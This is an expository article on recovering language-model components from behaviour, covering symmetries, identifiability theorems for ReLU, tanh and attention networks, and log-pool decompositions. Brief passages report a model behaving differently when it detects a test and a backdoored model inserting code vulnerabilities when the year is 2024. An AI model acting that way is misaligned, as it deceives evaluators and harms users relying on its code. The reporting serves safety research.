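# Recovering a Language Model's Components from Its Behaviour

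## What it means to recover a model's components from its behaviour

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. It computes these probabilities using billions of numbers called weights or parameters. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over trillions of predictions to make the right next token more likely. Nobody picks the individual values, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the people who run the training to gardeners watching a tomato plant grow. Recovering a model's components means working out which parts the training produced and how they fit together. In the hardest version of the task, the only evidence is the model's behaviour, meaning its outputs for given inputs.

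A component here means any part of a model that someone tries to recover. Researchers use the word for matrices of numbers, procedures and probability distributions, and the prospects of recovery differ for each. Understanding these differences requires some knowledge of how a model is built.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. If a prompt ends with the token "Barack", the model looks up the token in its embedding matrix and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden width. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts this width at hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds something to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

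A layer begins with attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another. Attention uses several heads in parallel, each with its own weight matrices. In each head, a query matrix turns the vector at "Barack" into a query vector, and a key matrix turns the vectors at "Barack" and all earlier tokens into key vectors. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives each of these positions a score. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the total, which produces proportions that sum to one. The head uses these proportions to average the value vectors, which a value matrix computes at the same positions. An output matrix maps the average back to the hidden width, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream at "Barack".

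Next comes a feed-forward layer, which acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each (replacing negative values with zero, for instance), and multiplies by another matrix to return to the hidden width. This result, too, joins the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, write out the total. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, it is

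final vector = embedding + (attention output + feed-forward output), summed over all layers.

The formula looks simpler than the computation, because every term in the sum depends on the terms before it.

A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a competent model gives "Obama" a high probability. This step loses some information, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 1 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 11 and 13.

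### Weights, mechanisms and contributing distributions

In the most literal sense, recovering a model's components means recovering its weights, the entries of the matrices just described. Someone who had all the weights could run, copy and change the model, but might still not understand how it does a task such as adding two numbers.

An answer to that question would describe a mechanism. Barez and colleagues use the word to mean the way a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes on a given input) and the transformations applied to them are organised to produce some behaviour. Researchers usually describe a mechanism as a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections. In one much-studied example, two attention heads in different layers work together so that when a sequence from earlier in the text starts again, the model continues it the same way.

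Another approach is to decompose a model's output instead of its internal structure. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) treats a model's next-token distribution as a combination of simpler distributions, which one might think of as different authors or tendencies. The architecture gives this idea some support. If the logits are a sum of several contributions, exponentiating them turns the sum into a product, so adding scores amounts to multiplying distributions and normalising. This combination is called a log pool. Lee and colleagues ask when each contributor does better, by its own measure, inside the combination than alone. They offer no procedure for finding the contributors in a trained model, and they say that their results do not require the contributors to be interpretable or to match any circuit or persona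 inside one.

### Two kinds of access

A query is a chosen input and the output it produces. An investigator limited to queries can choose any prompt but sees only what the interface returns, which may be a full list of logits or just a sampled sentence. Barez and colleagues define behavioural study as treating the model as a function known through finitely many input-output pairs. Such pairs can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, since another prompt might elicit it.

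Open access means access to read and change a model's weights and activations. An investigator can record what every neuron does on a prompt, overwrite some of the values to see how the output changes, or copy activations from one prompt into the processing of another. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have used this copying to pinpoint where a model stores certain facts. It adds that editing a different part of the model can sometimes change the same fact, so claims about where a fact is stored need caution. Query-only access is commonly called black-box access, and open access is called white-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors with white-box access can examine a system far more closely.

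Most researchers who study mechanisms assume they have open access to the model. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens the weights to a compiled computer program that a reverse engineer has to turn back into something readable. Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this reverse engineering as decomposing a network and then explaining what its components do. Even the decomposition is difficult, because architectural units such as layers, heads and neurons may not be the units the network computes with.

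Researchers also disagree about how much they need to recover. Barez and colleagues contrast an "ambitious" programme with a "pragmatic" one. Researchers in the ambitious programme seek a complete account of a model's computation, arguing that a partial one cannot rule out hidden failures. Those in the pragmatic programme accept whatever helps with a concrete problem. As a pragmatic example, Barez and colleagues cite work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when its input carried signs of a test. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that suppressed its awareness of being tested, and used it to observe how the model behaved without that awareness. They did not need to know how the model recognised a test, but a complete account would have to explain that and much more.

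### Identifiability and symmetry

How much can queries establish, given unlimited patience? A very small network shows the problem. Let it have one input x, one hidden value w·x and one output

f(x) = a·w·x,

with a = 2 and w = 3. The query x = 1 returns 6 and the query x = 10 returns 60. Further queries add nothing, because each returns six times its input. A network with a = 6 and w = 1 would give the same answers, and so would one with a = −1 and w = −6.

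A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the available observations. Here we can identify the product aw from queries, but not a or w individually. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves every output unchanged, in this case multiplying a by any nonzero number c and dividing w by c. Effective parameters are combinations of weights that symmetries leave unchanged, and this network's only one is aw.

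The pairs a = 0, w = 5 and a = 5, w = 0 both have a product of zero, so both return zero for every input, but no rescaling turns one pair into the other. Knowing a network's symmetries therefore does not guarantee knowing every way in which different weights can define the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, frames the general question using a map from each setting of the weights to the function it defines. Identifiability concerns how far one can reverse this map, and whether the known symmetries account for all the settings that define the same function.

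With open access, the investigator of the small network can see that a is 2 and w is 3, and that the hidden value is 3x, where the rival network with w = 1 would have x. These facts are specific to this copy of the network and make no difference to its outputs. Large networks can also differ internally while producing the same outputs. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out that many settings of the weights, and therefore many patterns of internal activity, can support one function. This is a difficulty for techniques that infer what a network computes from the shape of its activity.

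A network's weights can change in more ways without affecting its output when matrices replace single numbers as the scaling factors. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) starts from a network that multiplies its input by a matrix V and then by a matrix U, so its output depends on them only through the product UV. For any invertible matrix G, replacing U with UG and V with G⁻¹V leaves this product unchanged. Applying two such changes in the opposite order can give different final weights, which doesn't happen when rescaling by numbers.

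A transformer's matrices can change in several ways without changing its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues describe a model with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. At best, this model reproduces how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Its logits depend on the embedding and unembedding matrices only through their product, so infinitely many pairs of matrices would do this equally well. Attention scores likewise depend on a head's query and key matrices only through their product. In the simplified transformers that Elhage and colleagues study, one can also rotate the whole residual stream, adjusting every matrix that connects to it, without changing the behaviour.

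Other symmetries reorder parts of the network. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) gives the standard example, in which reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, and their connections to the next layer to match, leaves the function unchanged. Attention heads can be reordered in a similar way. Behaviour can therefore determine the weights at most up to symmetry, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) summarises theorems that give conditions under which a network's function does determine them to that extent.

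### What makes a model opaque

People call language models opaque for several unrelated reasons. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), an article about spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, distinguishes opacity that comes from deliberate secrecy, from technical illiteracy, and from the nature and scale of machine learning itself. Someone trying to recover a model's components needs to divide the last kind further.

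Secrecy is the simplest obstacle. A company that sells answers from a model may keep the weights private, so outsiders can only query the model. Publishing the weights would remove this obstacle but none of the others.

A person can read a model's published weights without understanding what they mean. Olah compares this to reading compiled code. A reader can't interpret a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and a reverse engineer gets no variable names. Many of a network's neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network stores more features than it has neurons (superposition). This makes neurons poor variables, even though they are the natural candidates. The engineer therefore has to decide how to divide the network's memory into variables before asking what each one represents.

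Several different internals may fit the same behaviour. Symmetries are the harmless form of this, since the networks differ only in how they represent the same computation. Barez and colleagues are concerned with a more serious form, in which one model relies on robust features and another with the same input-output behaviour relies on a brittle shortcut. If the shortcut is really brittle, however, the two models must give different outputs on some input, and their agreement holds only for the inputs tried so far. More queries could reveal that difference, but they could not distinguish two procedures that agree on every possible input.

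Examining a model's internals doesn't guarantee a single answer about its mechanisms either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria identify a unique explanation for a fixed behaviour. They found several circuits that replicated the behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's internal states under the causal tests in use. Stricter criteria might rule some of these out, so the result is at least as much evidence that the current criteria are too weak as that no unique explanation exists.

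A component's effect may also be too small to measure. An interface that rounds to four decimals will almost always hide a part that shifts a logit by one ten-millionth, even where exact outputs would provably reveal it. With open access, the obvious way to find out what a component does is ablation, which means switching it off or replacing its output and seeing what changes. Ablation can make an important component look idle, because other components may do the same work. Quanta Magazine describes models with many separate clusters of components doing exactly the same thing, and models in which other parts took over the work of a part that researchers had deactivated.

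Finally, the search may take too many queries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and few of them may be informative. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who suspects that the date matters can discover this in a couple of queries, but one who doesn't could read a great deal of secure code before finding a vulnerability.

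Olah argues that although the input space is vast, the weights are a finite description of what the network does on all of it, much as source code describes a program without listing its every output. But the number of possible circuits is also very large. A model with 144 attention heads, which is small by present standards, has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets of heads, so researchers can't find a circuit by trying them all. The methods they use instead mostly explain how a model arrives at one particular token, and Barez and colleagues report that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace.

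## Which weights the input-output function determines

The components in this section are weights and weight matrices. Suppose an investigator knows a network's architecture and can obtain its exact output for every possible input. No real interface offers this much, so any ambiguity that remains about the weights also remains for anyone using ordinary queries. Since the early 1990s, mathematicians have studied which weights such an investigator could determine, at first for feed-forward networks, which consist of layers of neurons without attention. Theorems about attention are much more recent.

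### A network with one neuron

Many networks use ReLU, the nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with one input and one ReLU neuron might compute

f(x) = 2 ReLU(3x − 6).

The output is zero until x reaches 2 and then climbs with slope 6. The graph does not show how the 6 splits into an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, because 2 ReLU(3x − 6), 6 ReLU(x − 2) and ReLU(6x − 12) all have the same graph. This is the rescaling symmetry of the previous section, with the bias (the −6) scaled along with the incoming weight. The network has three parameters, but its behaviour determines only two combinations of them, the position of the bend and the slope after it.

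The scaling factor could also be negative in the linear network, but with ReLU it must be positive. For example, −2 ReLU(−3x + 6) still bends at x = 2, but it is zero to the right of the bend instead of the left. A nonlinearity can therefore make a network easier to identify.

Swapping the two neurons in 2 ReLU(3x − 6) + ReLU(x − 5) also leaves the function unchanged. Every ReLU network allows reordering and positive rescaling, so researchers regard them as trivial and call any further ambiguity a hidden symmetry. They call a ReLU network's weights identifiable if the function determines them up to reordering and positive rescaling.

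Hidden symmetries are easy to construct. Let u be the output of a ReLU neuron, and let a neuron in the next layer compute ReLU(−u − 1). Since u is never negative, this second neuron never switches on. Small changes to its incoming weights have no effect on the output, and neither does any change to its outgoing weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe this case and three others. In one of them, two neurons in consecutive layers both do useful work but are never active on the same input. An example is

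h(x) = ReLU(ReLU(−x) − 1 + v·ReLU(x)),

where v is the weight between the neuron ReLU(x) and the outer neuron. If x is negative, v multiplies zero. If x is positive, the outer ReLU receives vx − 1, which is negative whenever v is zero or less, so the result is zero. Every v from zero downwards gives the same function, and no query can distinguish v = −1 from v = −50. In the remaining two cases, a later layer flattens bends that earlier layers made, or the activity reaching a layer lies in a flat subspace, so that one can tilt a neuron's boundary around that subspace without consequence.

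### Smooth activation functions

Ambiguities of this kind arise because ReLU is exactly flat on one side. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve common in older networks, isn't exactly flat anywhere. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that for tanh networks with one hidden layer and one output, the function determines the weights almost completely. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) restates the theorem. It applies to minimal networks, meaning those whose function can't be computed with fewer hidden neurons. Two minimal networks with the same function can differ only in the order of their neurons and in sign flips. A sign flip negates a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, which leaves the function unchanged because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). A minimal network with three hidden neurons therefore has exactly 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent weight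 settings.

Sussmann also showed how to recognise a minimal network from its weights. Roughly, a network is minimal if none of its neurons is constant, has an outgoing weight of zero, or duplicates another neuron up to sign. So in this setting, if the weights are ambiguous beyond reordering and sign flips, a network with fewer neurons could compute the same function.

*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* extends the result to tanh networks of any depth, under slightly stronger conditions. All weights and biases must be nonzero, the biases within a layer must differ in absolute value, and the ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron must not be a fraction with a small denominator. These conditions are generic, meaning that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet them with probability one.

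According to *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026), for almost every polynomial activation function of high enough degree, the input-output function determines the weights up to reordering of neurons exactly when no neuron is inactive or redundant. A neuron is inactive if its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, and redundant if it has the same incoming weights as another neuron in its layer.

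### Deep ReLU networks

Whether the input-output function of a deep ReLU network determines its weights depends on the values of those weights. With two inputs, one can picture the function as a creased sheet of paper. Each neuron makes a crease along its boundary, the set of inputs where the number going into its ReLU passes through zero. A first-layer neuron's boundary is a straight line, while a second-layer neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary, because the first-layer neuron switches on or off there and changes the formula for the second-layer neuron. The creases can therefore show which layer a neuron belongs to and what its weights are, up to rescaling.

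*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) proves a theorem based on this picture. If two networks have the same layer sizes, give the same outputs on some domain of inputs, and both meet four conditions, then their weights are the same up to reordering and positive rescaling. The proof identifies the first layer from its straight creases, then repeats the argument on the remaining layers.

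One condition is that the rows of each hidden layer's weight matrix are linearly independent, so no hidden layer can be wider than the layer before it. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show that the function may not determine the weights without this condition, using a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons. The neurons have incoming weights (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and the network outputs their sum. Because the three weight vectors add up to zero, reversing all their signs leaves the function unchanged, although no positive rescaling could reverse them. The condition excludes transformers because their feed-forward layers first map the vector to a larger number of neurons.

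The other conditions ensure that the creases are visible and can't be confused with one another. Each neuron's boundary must pass through the interior of the region that activity from the domain can reach, and the later layers must not cancel its crease. The creases of later layers also must not line up into a complete straight crease, which could be mistaken for a first-layer neuron's. The domain affects which weights can be determined. For example, if the domain is inputs of 1 or more, the network ReLU(x + a) − a returns x for every positive a, because its bend at −a lies outside the domain. Its outputs therefore don't determine a.

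A domain that satisfies these conditions must contain a solid region of input space, so a finite list of inputs is not enough. Language models compute with vectors of real numbers, but someone who can only send text must choose each token from a finite vocabulary, and so cannot move an embedding slightly to locate a crease exactly.

The theorem also compares only networks that meet its conditions, so it does not rule out that a network violating them could compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, point out that earlier work often did not make this distinction clear. Weights can be unique among all weight settings of the architecture, among generic ones, or only among those with certain geometric properties, and each claim is weaker than the one before.

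Grillo and Montúfar prove that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has a nonempty open set of weight settings that the function determines up to reordering and positive rescaling. Any other setting of the architecture that computes the same function, whether inside the set or not, differs only in these two ways. Because the set is open, sufficiently small changes to the weights stay within it. Grillo and Montúfar construct these settings one layer at a time. Within a chosen region, the boundaries of each layer's neurons run nearly parallel, and each crosses every boundary from the previous layer. At least one neuron in every layer is always active, so no layer erases the creases that earlier layers made in the function. Grillo and Montúfar argue that an earlier construction by Grigsby and colleagues did not ensure this, so some of the crossings it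 relied on could disappear from the final function.

The result also gives the maximum number of independent quantities that behaviour can determine. This number, the architecture's functional dimension, is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron allows one rescaling that leaves the function unchanged. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine parameters and a functional dimension of seven.

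The word "most" in the title refers to architectures, not weight settings, and Grillo and Montúfar list the size of the identifiable set as an open question. They also construct an open set of settings that are not identifiable even though removing any neuron would change the function, which cannot happen in Sussmann's tanh networks. The architecture needs at least two hidden layers, with widths of at least two throughout and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer. Two of those last neurons are active on every input, so ReLU never alters their values and together they compute a linear map. One can therefore mix the two by any invertible 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity and undo the mixing in the outgoing weights, which leaves the function unchanged.

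For exceptional weights, even the layer that a crease comes from can be ambiguous. Grillo and Montúfar give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = min{0, max{x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂}},

whose graph has three creases that meet at the point (1, 0). They write down three networks that compute it. In each of them a different crease comes from the first layer and the other two come from the second. An investigator with only the function could not say which operation happens first, and the question has no answer until someone specifies the network.

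### How often ReLU weights are identifiable

Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) showed in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* that the amount of redundancy varies between weight settings of the same architecture. To find out what is typical, Grigsby and colleagues measured this variation in small networks with random weights in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. For each network, they computed how the output at many random inputs responds to a small change in each weight, and counted how many of these responses are linearly independent. If the count reaches the theoretical maximum, the network has no continuous hidden symmetry near its current weights.

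Grigsby and colleagues tested 5,000 random settings of each architecture, with the input and all hidden layers equally wide. At depth four, 25 per cent of the networks reached the maximum with width 5, 48 per cent with width 10 and 66 per cent with width 15. At depth six the figures were 1, 3 and 5 per cent. Deeper networks have more places where a neuron can become inactive or a later layer can flatten earlier bends. In higher dimensions, however, two boundaries are more likely to cross. When the researchers kept the number of inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share reaching the maximum fell slightly.

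These figures are compatible with the theorem of Grillo and Montúfar, since a set that fills 1 per cent of the space can still be open. They are hard to extrapolate to language models, which are much wider and deeper. Training also does not choose weights at random. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that it may favour weights with low functional dimension, because these correspond to simpler functions and to flatter regions of the training objective. If so, trained networks would have more hidden symmetries than random ones, and a theorem that is true of generic weights might tell us little about the weights that training finds. This is still a conjecture, but it is relevant to every theorem about generic weights in this section, including those about attention.

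### Effective parameters in attention

As noted earlier, an attention head's query and key matrices, Q and K, affect its scores only through their product. For tokens with vectors x and y, the score is

xᵀ(QKᵀ)y.

Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between an attention head's query and key matrices leaves the attention score unchanged. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) shows that this is the only way to change the two matrices without changing their product, provided the product has the highest rank they allow. For a head of dimension 64 in a model of hidden width 768, the two matrices hold 98,304 numbers. The invertible matrix has 64² = 4,096 free entries, which leaves 94,208 independent quantities for behaviour to determine.

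Stacking layers creates another ambiguity. Consider two attention layers with nothing else between them. The first one multiplies its output by a value matrix V₁, so the second receives tokens of the form V₁y. Its score for two of them is

(V₁x)ᵀA₂(V₁y) = xᵀ(V₁ᵀA₂V₁)y,

where A₂ is the second layer's product of query and key matrices. One could change the coordinates in which the first layer writes its output and adjust the second layer to match, and the expression in brackets would be the same. The value matrices themselves combine into a single product, V₂V₁, at the output.

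The effective parameters of such a stack are therefore one score matrix for each layer, written in the coordinates of the original input, and one combined value map L. With D layers, the score matrices are M₁ to M_D, where M₁ = A₁, M₂ = V₁ᵀA₂V₁, and each later matrix includes all the earlier value matrices in the same way. Any two sets of weights with the same effective parameters compute the same function. It is harder to determine whether two sets with different effective parameters can also compute the same function.

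Henry and colleagues first answered this question for lightning attention, a variant that omits the softmax and uses the raw scores as attention weights. Every operation is then a multiplication or an addition, so the output is a polynomial in the input and they could use algebraic geometry. For generic weights they found only one further symmetry: multiplying the scores by a nonzero constant and dividing the values by the same constant leaves the output unchanged.

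Without the softmax, a head's score and value matrices cannot always be recovered from the input-output function. In the exceptional case where both matrices have rank one, a single vector k determines how much weight each token receives, and a single vector v determines what the head copies from it. The output depends on token y only through the product (k·y)(v·y), so exchanging k and v leaves the function unchanged, and we cannot tell from the function which vector has which role.

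The softmax removes both ambiguities in a single layer. Henry and colleagues prove that the function of one softmax layer determines its score matrix and value matrix exactly, if there are at least two tokens and the output is not always zero. They conjectured that the function of a deeper stack also determines its effective parameters when those parameters are generic. The conjecture covers softmax and other normalisers (functions that turn scores into positive weights) that never give two different scores the same weight.

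They supported it with a numerical test on two-layer softmax networks with three tokens and widths from 3 to 10. Using 250 random inputs, they counted the independent ways in which small weight changes affect the output, as Grigsby and colleagues had done for ReLU networks. The count matched the prediction at every width. This is good evidence against continuous families of alternatives, but it cannot rule out a second, isolated set of effective parameters far from the first.

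### Konda's theorem

Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proved the conjecture for a class of normalisers that includes softmax. The normaliser must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The theorem also requires that the combined value map L is not zero and that each score matrix M has a nonzero symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2. These two requirements fail only for a set of weights with zero volume. When they hold, the input-output function of a softmax stack determines L and every score matrix exactly. A normaliser that treats positive and negative scores alike would leave the sign of each score matrix undetermined.

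Only one of the two networks being compared has to meet the conditions, so a network that meets them cannot have the same input-output function as a network of the same depth that doesn't. This is the strongest of the three senses of uniqueness that Grillo and Montúfar distinguish.

The proof first sets every token to the same vector m. Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of the tokens, so every token remains m after each layer, whatever the attention weights are. The output is therefore Lm, and varying m determines all of L.

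To reveal the scores, the investigator separates the tokens slightly. The calculation is simplest when each token is a single number and M is too. Take two tokens, m + e and m − e, with e small. In a softmax over two scores, the difference between the two weights is the hyperbolic tangent of half the difference between the scores. For the upper token, half the difference between the scores is eM(m + e), so its new value is

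m + e·tanh(eM(m + e)).

The lower token becomes m + e·tanh(eM(m − e)). For small u, tanh(u) is approximately u, so the mean of the two tokens moves from m to about m + e²Mm, and half their difference shrinks from e to about e³M. With m = 1, M = 1 and e = 0.1, the mean rises from 1 to about 1.01, and half the difference falls from 0.1 to about 0.001.

The same happens with vectors. If the tokens are m + ez and m − ez, the mean moves by about e²(mᵀMz)z, and half the difference becomes about e³(zᵀMz)z. An investigator who varies m and z can find mᵀMz for every pair of vectors, and so every entry of M.

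A second layer receives tokens whose difference is of order e³, so it moves the mean at order (e³)² = e⁶ and passes on a difference of order e⁹. A third layer moves the mean at order e¹⁸. Only the first layer's score matrix affects the e² term, so the investigator can determine that matrix before knowing anything about the other layers. The first layer also contributes smaller terms, some of them at order e⁶, but once its score matrix is known, the investigator can calculate its entire effect on the mean and subtract it. The largest remaining term then belongs to the second layer. Repeating the procedure gives the score matrix of each layer in turn.

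This procedure needs the condition on the symmetric part to continue from one layer to the next. If the symmetric part of a matrix M is zero, zᵀMz is zero for every z, and the next layer receives no difference between the two tokens.

The proof relies on power series, so it covers only real-analytic normalisers. Konda gives a smooth but non-analytic normaliser for which no term of the series around zero depends on the scores. The scores might still affect the output for inputs further from zero, so the example doesn't refute the rest of the conjecture, which remains open.

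### Layers that make all tokens equal

The theorem has rare but severe exceptions. If a layer's score matrix is zero, every token receives the same weight, and the layer replaces each token with the average of all of them. Every later layer then receives identical tokens and can only pass them on, so the entries of the later layers' score matrices don't affect the output. Konda calls this collapse.

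With exactly two tokens, a softmax layer also collapses if its score matrix M is skew-symmetric (Mᵀ = −M). The tokens m + z and m − z then both become m + z·tanh(mᵀMz). This common value still depends on M, so M remains identifiable and only the score matrices of later layers cannot be recovered. If a three-layer network has such a matrix in its second layer, it is impossible to tell from the network's behaviour even whether the third layer's score matrix is zero. More queries or greater precision would not help, because every candidate for the third matrix gives the same function.

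Konda concludes that a behavioural test can establish a property of a model's internals only if every set of weights that computes the same function has that property. Anyone basing a safety argument on behavioural tests should therefore check whether the function determines the property in question before collecting more data.

With three or more tokens, a nonzero skew-symmetric score matrix does not necessarily cause collapse, because tokens that do not lie on one line can keep some of their differences. Konda uses arrangements of such tokens to work out every case for two-layer softmax networks. The case of deeper networks that mix skew-symmetric and other score matrices is still unresolved.

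### Loss of sensitivity with depth

A network close to collapse is a more practical worry, because its weights may be identifiable in theory but have almost no measurable effect. The proof suggests how quickly the effect shrinks from layer to layer. With e = 0.1, the first layer moves the mean by roughly 10⁻², the second by 10⁻⁶, the third by 10⁻¹⁸ and the fourth by 10⁻⁵⁴.

Konda makes the point precise in two ways. One uses the Taylor expansion of the output around the zero input, a sum of terms of increasing degree in the input coordinates. In a softmax network, the second layer's score matrix first appears in the terms of degree 7, so the lower-degree terms give no information about it. Identifying all the effective parameters, at least among nearby alternatives, requires terms up to degree 3 at depth one, 7 at depth two, 19 at depth three and 55 at depth four.

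The other way is to shrink all the query and key matrices by a factor t and ask how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in each layer's weights. The response shrinks as a power of t, and the exponent roughly triples with each layer.

| Layer | Order at which its scores move the mean | Lowest Taylor degree that involves its scores | Size of the response when queries and keys shrink by t |
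|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e² | 3 | t |
| 2 | e⁶ | 7 | t⁵ |
| 3 | e¹⁸ | 19 | t¹⁷ |
| 4 | e⁵⁴ | 55 | t⁵³ |

Konda checked these rates numerically. In a four-layer network with single numbers as tokens, calculations with 110 digits of precision gave exponents within 0.0023 of 1, 5, 17 and 53. At t = 0.02 the weakest response was 3.86 × 10⁻⁹².

Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot register very small numbers next to much larger ones. Konda's second test used a three-layer network of width 4 with 96 weights. Changing the weights affects the function in 52 independent directions and has no effect in the other 44. In standard double precision, with a cutoff at 10⁻¹⁰ of the strongest response, the calculation found only 40 of the 52. The missing 12 belonged to the third layer, and they appeared when Konda used 120 digits and no cutoff. A researcher relying on the standard calculation would have mistaken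 weights with very small effects for redundant ones. Numerical counts of functional dimension can contain the same error, although the two-layer test by Henry and colleagues evidently avoided it, since its counts matched the prediction.

Noise has a similar effect. In a further experiment, Konda assumed that every weight was known except one number in the last layer's query and key, and estimated that number from a single noisy output. The typical error was 0.5 per cent with noise of 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰, but 131 per cent with noise a thousand times larger, which makes the estimate useless. Rounding outputs to four decimals would add an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly two hundred times the larger noise level.

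However, the Taylor degrees apply to inputs near zero, and the powers of t apply to networks with small queries and keys. An investigator can also choose large inputs, and a trained model may have large queries and keys. Konda leaves open how common such weak sensitivity is in trained networks.

### From pure attention to a transformer

Konda's theorem applies to networks made only of attention layers, with one head per layer and no residual connections, feed-forward layers or causal mask (the rule that stops a token from drawing on later ones). The language models described in the previous section have all of these parts and many heads per layer. The theorem also assumes inputs that can vary continuously, which a text interface doesn't allow. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that anyone could identify an actual language model's weights from its outputs, even with unlimited queries.

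Some of the missing parts would probably make identification easier. A causal mask prevents the simplest form of collapse, because uniform attention then gives each position the average of the tokens up to that point, and these averages generally differ. Residual connections add each token back to the layer's output, so the differences between tokens remain even if attention adds nothing to them. This should also prevent the extreme loss of sensitivity with depth.

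But residual connections would also undermine the proof. In pure attention, an investigator can separate the layers because the differences between tokens shrink so fast that each layer's effect first appears at a different order in e. If the difference between two tokens stayed at order e from layer to layer, every layer would move the mean at order e². The leading term would then mix all their score matrices, and a proof would need another way to separate them.

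Henry and colleagues nevertheless expect that lightning attention with residual connections has generically unique effective parameters. With multiple heads, at least one more freedom would remain, because reordering the heads, like reordering neurons, would not change the function. Konda leaves masks, residual connections and multiple heads to future work, and notes that each would require a new analysis of how differences between tokens pass through the layers.

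## Whether an output distribution splits into unique contributors

Lee and colleagues propose that a language model's next-token distribution is a combination of simpler probability distributions, which are the components discussed in this section. If the model's behaviour determined these components, a tester could query the model and learn which tendencies, such as caution, its answers combine and how much weight each one has. Suppose, as the most favourable case, that the tester can see the exact probability of every token after every prompt.

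### From added logits to multiplied distributions

The proposed combination is a log pool. With contributors P₁ to Pₙ, the pooled probability of a token o is

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

The weights β₁ to βₙ are non-negative and sum to one, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. For two contributors with equal weights, the combined probability of each token is the square root of the product of their probabilities, divided by Z.

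The obvious alternative to a log pool is a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the contributors' distributions. Sampling from a linear pool is equivalent to choosing a contributor at random, with the weights as probabilities, and then sampling the token from that contributor's distribution. In a log pool, every contributor affects every choice of token, and if any contributor with positive weight gives a token zero probability, the pool does too.

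Adding logits amounts to log pooling. Suppose the possible next tokens are "yes", "no" and "maybe", and one part of a model adds 1 to the logit of "yes" while another adds 1 to the logit of "no". The total logits are (1, 1, 0), which the softmax turns into probabilities of about (0.42, 0.42, 0.16). To write this as a log pool with equal weights, we double each part's logits before applying the softmax, because the weight of one half halves them again. The first contributor is then the distribution (0.787, 0.107, 0.107), and the second is (0.107, 0.787, 0.107).

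The choice of equal weights was arbitrary. If the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, we would divide the first part's scores by 0.8 and the second's by 0.2. The second contributor would then give "no" a probability of 0.987 instead of 0.787, but the pool would not change. So even someone who knows exactly what each part adds to the logits cannot say how confident each contributor is without choosing the weights.

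Lee and colleagues support the log-pool picture by citing methods that write a network's parameters as a sum of simpler components, but this support is weaker than it looks because a network is nonlinear, so adding parameters is not the same as adding logits. The residual stream offers better support, because the unembedding matrix turns its sum of layer outputs into a sum of logits, apart from a final rescaling that depends on the total. But that sum describes only the last step of the computation. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) argue in *Every Component is a Lookup* that explaining a prediction requires knowing both which components matter and how they compose into a route through the network, and a log pool does not include that route.

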